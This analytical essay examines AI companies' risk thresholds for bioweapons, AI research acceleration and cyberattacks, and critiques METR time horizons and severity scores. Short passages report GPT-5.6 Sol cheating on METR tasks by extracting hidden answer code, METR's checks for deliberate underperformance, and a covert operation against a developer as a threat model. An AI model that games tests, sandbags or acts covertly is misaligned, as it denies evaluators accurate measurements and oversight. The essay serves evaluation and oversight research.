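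Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the old threshold. If a model crosses it, the company plans to extend its existing safeguards to more kinds of biological work and to share the most worrying threats with policymakers. The heavier measures, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, are recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. This makes a self-serving motive less likely, but it also means Anthropic could have said that models had crossed the old threshold without committing itself to the heavier measures.

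The old wording needed revision, and Anthropic was open about its flaws. But Anthropic could have kept significant help to expert teams as a lower threshold with its own safeguards, and added the replacement of specialists as a higher one. Outsiders would then have had a record that the lower threshold had been crossed, and speeding up existing teams would still count.

### How the new wording could go stale

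Anthropic has since judged several models against the new text. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as having the capabilities for known weapons but not for novel ones, and it later reached the same conclusion about novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR independently reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision and noted how much it relied on evaluations that require a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for this threshold newer than the RNA design task.

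Such evaluations get harder as the human standard rises. If only a few hundred people worldwide are good enough to serve as the comparison, a company can't recruit many of them, and those it does recruit may disagree about what counts as good work. Models have already passed the available specialists on written knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, above every expert who took it. Models still differ from leading specialists mostly in judgement. SecureBio's own scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because of its limited judgement and perspective. They based this finding on conversations with the model, and a company would struggle to turn it into a pass mark.

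Replacing a specialist is also a hard condition for a model with uneven abilities to meet. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that models beat experts most clearly on well-documented, code-heavy tasks, and were closer to expert level where the work required biological creativity. A team of recent PhDs might supply enough creativity to make up the difference. It would then be a matter of interpretation whether the model had "functionally substituted" for a specialist or only helped a capable team manage without one, but the risk would be the same in both cases.

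The new text refers to expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. The word "currently" could cause trouble later, and the 2023 footnote doesn't apply to that phrase. If models make the expertise widely available, the main barrier will be something else, such as materials or laboratory access. Read literally, the threshold would then no longer cover new models, even though they would be at least as dangerous as the first model to cross it.

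A model might also design an agent by a method that no specialist knows. A team couldn't have got the same result by recruiting one of the world's few hundred experts, so the model would not be substituting for anybody. Anthropic would surely treat such a model as dangerous, but would again have to set aside the literal meaning of its threshold.

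## Measuring AI by how long a task takes people

Once a model has outscored every specialist a company can recruit, the company has no higher human score to compare it with. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring tasks in the working hours they take people, instead of using human scores as the mark to beat.

### From timed people to a curve

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success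 rate against the logarithm of human time. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks of each of three lengths.

| Human time | Tasks completed | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 of 10 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 5 of 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 2 of 10 | 1 to 4 |

The odds fall to a quarter each time the tasks get four times as long. The curve that fits these results is

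success rate = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, here two hours. The 80% horizon is 30 minutes. On a curve of the same shape, a better model with an eight-hour horizon would complete 80% of the two-hour tasks and 94% of the 30-minute ones. (In METR's real fits, the steepness of the curve also differs between models.)

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a simple explanation for such gaps, that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work. Under that rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes for GPT-5. The measured figure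 is much lower, so GPT-5 failed more of the short tasks than the rule predicts.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker who misuses a model mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

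### A scale without a fixed ceiling

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Unlike a test score, which cannot exceed 100%, it has no upper limit, because tasks can always be longer. METR proposed the measure in a 2025 paper, which found that horizons had doubled about every seven months. The same scale covers models released since 2019, most of which would have scored either zero or nearly full marks on any one conventional test. GPT-5 and every stronger model since would have passed a two-hour threshold, but they can still be compared by their horizons.

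The scale also still works once models outperform the people METR timed, unlike the expert scores in virology, which stopped being useful when models surpassed them. A task that takes a person eight hours is still an eight-hour task if a model does it faster or more reliably.

METR's latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20. It reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times if it doubled every seven months.

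### Where the tasks run out

Any set of tasks has a longest task, even if the scale has no upper limit. Most tasks in METR's original set of 170 took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) expanded the set in January 2026, raising the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But METR's *Progress Report December-February 2026* already described the expanded set as "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

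To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Suppose a set has six tasks that take people more than 16 hours, and a model completes all six. A model with a true success rate of 61% on such tasks would do this about 5% of the time, and a model that never fails would do it every time. The result shows that the model's horizon is probably above 16 hours, but puts almost no upper limit on it.

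In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, an improvement that takes models about 13 months at the current doubling rate. The measurement therefore could not distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model a year ahead of it.

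Cheating adds a separate uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR said the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. In the invented example, suppose a model appears to complete five of ten eight-hour tasks but cheats on three of those five. Its horizon is eight hours if METR accepts all five, two hours if it counts the three as failures, and 3.2 hours if it discards them, leaving two successes in seven.

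None of these treatments is obviously right for a safety decision, because a model that gets the answer by exploiting a bug has shown that it can find and exploit bugs but not that it can do the task.

### What METR changed in November

Kinniment and colleagues' new set includes tasks that would take people much longer and tasks that are more open-ended. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

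Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too.

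Longer tasks fix the old set's main fault but make it harder to compare new horizons with old ones. In January, Cotra forecast a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and in March she called her software forecasts much too conservative. METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, but she had been forecasting results on its earlier kind of task. If the new tasks are harder for models than old tasks that take people the same time, the same models would have had longer horizons on the old set. The November figure is close to her January forecast, but it therefore doesn't show that she was wrong to change her mind.

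### Whose hours they are

The people being timed are skilled but new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and thinks its figures probably overestimate how long the work takes someone who already knows the project. If a regular employee could do an eight-hour task in two hours, a model with an eight-hour horizon may save that employee only two hours of work.

People also vary widely in how long they take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum writer, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it averages times. Including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times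 alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is twice as long too, and the growth rate stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the rate. For example, METR may have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. They would finish faster than typical professionals, so METR would underestimate the length of long tasks and therefore recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

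Pay has a similar effect, since a contractor with little to gain from finishing a long task may give up. This is roughly why METR has played down its data on how often people succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using the data anyway. It proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than people, instead of requiring a fixed 50% success rate. If people complete 40% of 16-hour tasks and a model completes 45%, the model is better than people at that length, although its 50% horizon is shorter than 16 hours. Horizons doubled every 1.9 months on this measure, compared with every 6.8 months on METR's over the same period.

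The proposal compares models with people more fairly, but it again puts a ceiling on what can be measured. Once a model is more reliable than people at every task length tested, their reliability curves no longer cross and the measure is undefined. This may already be happening on METR's coding tasks, where models now usually match or beat people.

AI tools may cause the most trouble for this measure in future. Suppose a programmer needs eight hours for a task alone and two hours with an AI assistant. If METR timed people with assistants, the task would count as two hours, and a model that could barely complete it would appear to have a two-hour horizon instead of an eight-hour one. To keep the unit constant, METR has to time people working without AI, but its own trial with developers showed that many now refuse to work that way. METR also notes that many developers run AI agents on several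 tasks at once, so the time they take to finish one task no longer measures how much work it requires.

### Equal hours, unequal difficulty and risk

A tenfold increase in horizon can represent different amounts of progress depending on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human completion time. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

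Outside software, the time a task takes people is a weaker guide to how hard it is for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer work and estimates how long each task takes a skilled user. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents. But of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard, mostly because agents had trouble seeing and operating the screen. A single time horizon would not show these failures on short tasks.

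The gap is wider still in companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, the comparison implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

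How bad that figure looks depends heavily on the 80% requirement. Staff sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, and if a fifth of requests at every length are impossible, even a perfect model has no 80% horizon. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. Other evidence supports the broader finding, though. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks are used.

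Task length is also a weak measure of risk because it doesn't reflect how much harm a task could do. Tidying a database and breaking into a hospital's network count the same if each takes a person eight hours. METR counts only work that people couldn't easily split up, so it treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated, not as a thousand-hour task. That is the right choice for measuring difficulty, but some harm comes from doing many short tasks, and a model with a one-hour horizon could cause it.

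### A mark of concern in hours

The companies' thresholds give no hour figures, so evaluators have had to decide how long a time horizon should cause concern. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 as an assessment of whether that model, or models soon after it, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. Besides measuring GPT-5's ability, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and obtained OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

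Suppose an evaluator in August 2025 had set a threshold of concern at 24 hours (an invented figure), reasoning that a model that could not do three working days of software work also could not carry out a long covert operation against its developer. GPT-5's horizon was less than a tenth of that threshold, so the evaluator could have been quite confident that the model was below it, even if the estimates of how long the tasks take people were wrong by a factor of two.

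At a doubling every seven months, GPT-5's successors would have taken about two years to reach 24 hours. They took at most 15 months.

Crossing the mark now would mean less than the evaluator intended. The best public models have a horizon of 27 hours on well-specified tasks with checkable answers, yet they fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. A covert operation would have no clear instructions or automatic checks, and the model would have to judge what the people watching it might notice. These differences suggest that the mark triggers too early. It could also trigger too late if many copies of a model can divide a dangerous operation into shorter tasks, because the evaluator may have assumed that one model would carry it out as one long task.

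Like the virology score that became a precondition, a threshold of this kind is therefore better for clearing models than for judging them dangerous. Even that use requires a wide margin, because a 2.3-fold error in the hours corresponds to more than four months of progress at the current rate, long enough for a company to release another model. An evaluator who wants to keep a fixed threshold should state the task set, the success rate and the people timed along with the number of hours, because changing any of them can move a model across the threshold.

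### Running out of upper bounds

To show that a model is below a threshold, a company needs an upper bound on the model's ability, which it can get only from tasks the model tries and fails. METR's warnings about saturation imply that such tasks are running out. To keep measuring stronger models, METR has to design longer tasks, and timing people on each new one takes longer and costs more than on the last.

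Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks at the current 27-hour horizon takes 2,700 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the equivalent tasks a year from now will be ten times as long. Timing those would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work, not counting attempts by people who give up. Each person would need nearly seven weeks for a single task, and in that time the horizon would get about halfway to doubling again.

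Failing a task doesn't show the limit of a model's ability if the model underperformed on purpose. METR warns that capable models may do this on evaluations, and it is improving the automated monitors it uses to detect it. METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to have underperformed deliberately, partly by reading its reasoning, but that check works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing.

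*BRIDGE* (2026) uses models' results to estimate how long tasks take people, so researchers can place a new set of tasks on the scale without a new human study. This should work well where tasks that are hard for models also take people a long time. It would overestimate the time for tasks that are hard for models but quick for people, as many in OSWorld 2.0 are. It also provides little information about tasks longer than any that people have done, or tasks that every model fails.

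The open-ended tasks in METR's November post are another response. As long as METR's staff find none of the models' evaluation designs useful, the tasks show something that models can't yet do. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the move towards more creative tests but said that much more work was needed. Such tests have no natural unit, and their results depend on the taste of a few judges. They also show limits only in the ability they test. Poor evaluation designs are good evidence that a model can't yet run METR's research, but weak evidence that it can't break into a network.

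Naam proposes relying less on benchmarks and more on records of what models do at work. Those records contain many failures, so they don't have the saturation problem. Naam wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. But the records are hard to use for setting an upper bound, because staff give models harder work as the models improve, which can keep the success rate flat while ability rises. The companies also choose what to publish, and a model that does badly at loosely described office work may still do very well at an attack with a clear goal and immediate feedback.

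## Thresholds for AI that does AI research

AI companies now use their models for AI research, and this work has its own threshold. If AI systems take it over, stronger models may arrive much sooner, along with every other danger in the frameworks. Anthropic's threshold also covers automation in energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company tests AI research first and gives this risk as one reason.

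In 2025 Anthropic compared its models with one junior employee. It now compares them with its whole research staff, or compares the pace of AI progress with what it would be without AI's help.

### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. That level was easy to picture and seemed easy to test by giving a model a new employee's work.

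By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%.

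If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, all of them would have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring. In fact, five employees first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%, and one had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. It warned that questioning only the people with worrying answers can push the result towards low risk. The survey also asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

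METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because the developers in its 2025 trial had believed that AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, based partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of science. But evidence from public use comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

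The threshold also had a flaw that a better survey would not have fixed. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, making progress many times faster, while people still chose the overall direction. METR suggested also tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research, which would give earlier signs of a change in pace.

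### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Anthropic's current threshold, in force since July 2026, is met if its models can fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

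OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds based on pace. Anterola and colleagues compare the three companies' wording, quoting Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Company | Required pace | Compared with | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Double | The rate expected without AI, and the fastest sustained rate seen without it | Defined by a year's progress |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Five times as fast | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Several months" |
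| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating" | "Historical rates" | Not stated |

OpenAI's baseline is the easiest to identify because it is tied to a specific year, 2024. Its example is an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that such an improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024. But the amount of improvement varies between model generations, so OpenAI would have to judge whether two improvements were equivalent.

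Google DeepMind doesn't specify which historical period to compare against, and it gives no number. If progress was faster in 2024 than in the decade before it, the same new model could represent a substantial acceleration over the decade's rate but an ordinary gain over the 2024 rate. The company can wait to settle this until it has to assess such a model, but by then it will know which answer is more convenient.

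### Why nine becomes 81

To illustrate a doubled rate, Anthropic starts with a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". These gains multiply, so two such years produce an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9). Doubling the rate means achieving that in one year, and an 18-fold scale-up would fall well short.

The change looks less dramatic when written as doubling times. If growth in effective scale rises from nine times a year to 81 times a year, the doubling time falls from about 3.8 months to 1.9 months.

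AI that speeds up research may do little to speed up the construction of data centres. If computing power still grows threefold in the year in Anthropic's example, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient for the total gain to reach 81-fold. That is three years of threefold gains in one, so algorithmic progress has to run three times as fast for total progress to run twice as fast.

Tripling researchers' output may not triple algorithmic progress. Experiments take time and computing power, and extra work brings smaller gains if staff have already tried the best ideas. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

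The size of the difference is disputed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 130 Anthropic employees surveyed in March 2026 gave a median estimate that AI had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, rejects that estimate if "productivity" means how fast people get through their work, and offers a guess that a fivefold speed-up would then be enough.

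The disagreement could decide whether a company has crossed the threshold. If we assume, as a simplification, that overall progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a fourfold speed-up would make progress about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's estimate and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's, both short of a doubling. If the survey instead showed an eightfold speed-up, progress would be about 2.4 times as fast on Redwood's estimate, which would cross the threshold, but only 1.5 times as fast on Anthropic's, which would fall well below it.

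### A formula for the pace

Anterola and colleagues propose measuring progress directly from models' scores. They use a capability index, which combines results on many tests into one number, and compare successive frontier models from the same company. If C is a model's score and t its release date, the rate of improvement between an older model and a newer one is

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old).

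They divide this by r₀, the slope of the trend over a fixed earlier period. A company crosses the threshold if

r / r₀ ≥ 5, over a gap of at least three months.

They applied this to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read from Anthropic's charts. Claude 3 Opus scored 122 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 138 just under a year later, so the baseline is about 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is about 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline. To cross the threshold, Mythos Preview would have needed to gain 30 points and score 175.

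The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's threshold. Anterola and colleagues argue that three months at five times the normal pace produces as much extra progress as a year at Anthropic's doubled pace. In Anthropic's example, a year at double speed produces an 81-fold scale-up instead of a ninefold one. Three months at five times the speed produces about a 15.6-fold scale-up instead of a 1.7-fold one. Both scale-ups are nine times what the normal pace would produce in the same period.

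However, the two rules match only for those durations. A company that progressed at three times the baseline for two years would make six years of progress without ever crossing the fivefold threshold. If AI was the cause, it would cross Anthropic's threshold within the first year. Mythos Preview, for example, gained about ten points more in 134 days than the baseline trend would have delivered. If that trend is used for both of Anthropic's comparisons, a doubled rate would require 16.4 extra points in a year. At the same pace, Anthropic would have reached that in just over seven months.

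Anterola and colleagues intend their figure as a minimum that every company should accept, and companies could adopt stricter ones. The figure is defensible as a minimum, but it would be a poor warning of sustained acceleration.

### Moving trends and frequent releases

The trend has to come from a fixed period. Suppose a company gains 16 points in one year, then 24, 36, 54 and 81 in the following years. Its pace is 2.25 times the first year's by the third year and just over five times by the fifth. If the company instead compares each year with the one before, it finds a pace 1.5 times as fast every year and never crosses the threshold.

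Using a fixed baseline still requires choosing which period to use. Anterola and colleagues consider 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic used until version 3.0 of its policy, and 2024 alone, which OpenAI's threshold uses. The longer period gives a steadier estimate. But if progress was already speeding up, 2024 alone gives a steeper trend, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

The simplest version of the rule doesn't work when a company releases models frequently. Suppose a company releases a model every two months and each scores 30 points higher than the last. Its pace is 180 points a year, 11 times the baseline, but no two successive models are three months apart, so it can't meet the rule's second condition. Anterola and colleagues solve this by comparing each model with an earlier one released at least three months before. They therefore compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5 instead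 of its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only 61 days before Mythos Preview. Using Opus 4.6 would have given a ratio of 3.29.

Delayed releases cause the opposite problem. If Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview for another 134 days, the measured pace would have halved, even though the model would have been just as capable and staff could have used it all along. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company. Outsiders often don't know that date, so the calculation may need an auditor.

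A one-point error in the measured gain also changes the ratio by roughly a quarter, because the baseline trend adds only about four points in three months. The formula also lags. A company makes the gain from one model to the next before the newer model can help with research, so the formula measures acceleration caused by older models, and the actual pace may already be higher.

### The pace nobody can observe

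In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold compared the pace of progress only with the rate expected without significant help from AI. Suppose computing power became scarcer and progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, but AI doubled it again. That would be the acceleration the April wording required, even though overall progress would be no faster than before.

Anthropic decided in July that this should not count, and added the comparison with the fastest sustained rate seen without AI. It reasoned that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, progress may continue steadily instead of accelerating. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

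The change makes the threshold easier to check, because Anthropic can measure a past rate. It also makes the threshold harder to reach and relies on the cancelling factors lasting. If the supply of computing power recovered while AI was still doubling the pace, progress could suddenly become twice as fast. A company following the April wording would already have put its safeguards in place by then.

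Both versions still require an estimate of how fast AI would advance without AI's help. As models do more of the research, that rate becomes impossible to observe. To measure it, a company would need a comparable team to work without AI long enough to build several models. METR could not get enough developers to do even half their tasks without AI, and a leading company would give up months of progress to run this test.

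Projecting the old trend forward avoids the experiment but assumes that nothing else has changed. Companies have more staff, larger budgets and better chips than they did in 2024, so progress might have sped up even without AI's help. Asking researchers how much AI helps them means relying on their judgement, and someone then has to convert individual output into overall progress. Anthropic's and Redwood's estimates of that conversion differ by a factor of eight.

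Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. For example, models went from reproducing about 20% of published results on a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating it 15 months later. This shows only that they became better at part of a researcher's job.

Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether faster progress has other causes, such as a sudden increase in computing power. They also argue that it justifies more safety measures whatever the cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other risk. They are right about measures that depend on time, such as how often a company tests its models, but the cause still matters for predicting what happens next. Acceleration from a larger budget ends when the budget stops growing, but AI that accelerates research can produce better models that accelerate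 it further.

### How much research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings. The estimate indicates how much AI research models can do, but it doesn't measure the overall pace of AI development.

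If Claude's 26% came on top of everything people would have done anyway, the total amount of work would be about 1.35 times as large (1 divided by 0.74). That is far from double, and more work may not bring equally more progress. The total gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if much of the extra work has little value. The share alone is therefore not enough to tell whether Anthropic has met its pace condition. But it does show that the company was far from handing over all its research, and the share was rising very quickly.

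In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report from November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A system may therefore meet OpenAI's definition and still fail more than half of these shorter tasks.

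*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for running finished models. A company could therefore automate nearly all its monitoring without getting much closer to replacing its research staff.

The success rate can stay down if staff give agents harder work as the agents improve, and it can go up if staff learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many possible bottlenecks.

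Cost is less of an obstacle to replacement. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If a researcher costs a company $500,000 a year, or about $2,200 per working day, Anthropic's threshold would allow a replacement to cost five times as much, about $11,000 a day. At the median level of spending, then, whether the threshold is met depends mainly on whether models can do the work.

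### The latest findings on the thresholds

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic's clearest evaluations were saturated and no longer registered gains in ability. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on the company's estimate of how fast the work would have gone without AI, which it could not observe.

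In November, METR published an outside assessment based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup.

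METR compares the pace of progress with the pace a year earlier, while Anthropic's threshold compares it with what the pace would be without AI. Suppose Anthropic's pace a year earlier was 1.0, of which AI contributed 0.1, and is now 2.0. If the pace without AI would still be 0.9, AI has made progress 2.2 times as fast. If more staff and computing power would have raised it to 1.4, AI has made progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Only the first case would count as a doubling under Anthropic's threshold, although METR would measure a doubling in both. The threshold also concerns models' overall capabilities, which may be improving more slowly than their performance on well-specified tasks.

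METR's estimate makes the August conclusion look much less secure, though it does not prove that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. A company that finds its pace has doubled in a year, largely because of AI, should have to explain why it believes the threshold is still some way off.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, so on this evidence it is further away, if OpenAI's pace is anything like Anthropic's. Its High threshold, a model as useful to every researcher as a capable mid-career engineer, is much closer to the "research intern" that OpenAI says it has built. An intern that needs well-defined tasks may still fall short of such an engineer, but OpenAI's success rates don't show whether it does, because OpenAI doesn't compare them with an engineer's on the same tasks.

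Outsiders have little chance of checking any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to take METR's interpretation largely on trust, and METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

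*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could check when models became available to staff, how much computing power each project used and how the company estimated what its pace would have been without AI. Publishing these figures regularly, starting before AI leads most of the work, would give later evaluators a record they could not reconstruct.

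## Cyber thresholds and severity scores that assume a human attacker

Computer security evaluators measured risk against human attackers long before AI companies wrote thresholds. Nobody can make a product secure against every attack, so evaluators estimate how hard a person would have to work to exploit a weakness. One that takes an expert months counts as less serious than one that takes a beginner an afternoon. AI agents make these estimates unreliable because they do skilled work quickly for people who lack the skill. Jackson and colleagues report that in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to run a data-extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month.

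### An expert's month, in points

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. Evaluators who follow its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) rate the "attack potential" an attack requires by adding up points for five factors: elapsed time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, opportunity to reach it, and equipment. An attack that takes a day or less scores 0 for time, while one that takes a month scores 4, three months 10, and more than six months 19. A layman scores 0 for expertise, a proficient person 3, an expert 6, and a group of experts from different fields 8.

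Suppose an expert needs a month to exploit a weakness in some networked software and has to write the attack programs. Later, a layman gives the job to a generally available AI agent, which finishes within a day.

| Factor | Expert, one month | Layman with an AI agent, one day |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product (public) | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity (unlimited access) | 0 | 0 |
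| Equipment | 4 (specialised) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 14 | 0 |
| Rating | Moderate | Basic |

The Basic band runs from 0 to 9 points, Enhanced-Basic from 10 to 13, Moderate from 14 to 19 and High from 20 to 24. A product certified to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers may keep a 14-point weakness, because only stronger attackers should be able to use it. If the same weakness scored 0, the product would fail at every level of certification. If the evaluator counted the agent as specialised equipment, the weakness would score 4 and the product would still fail.

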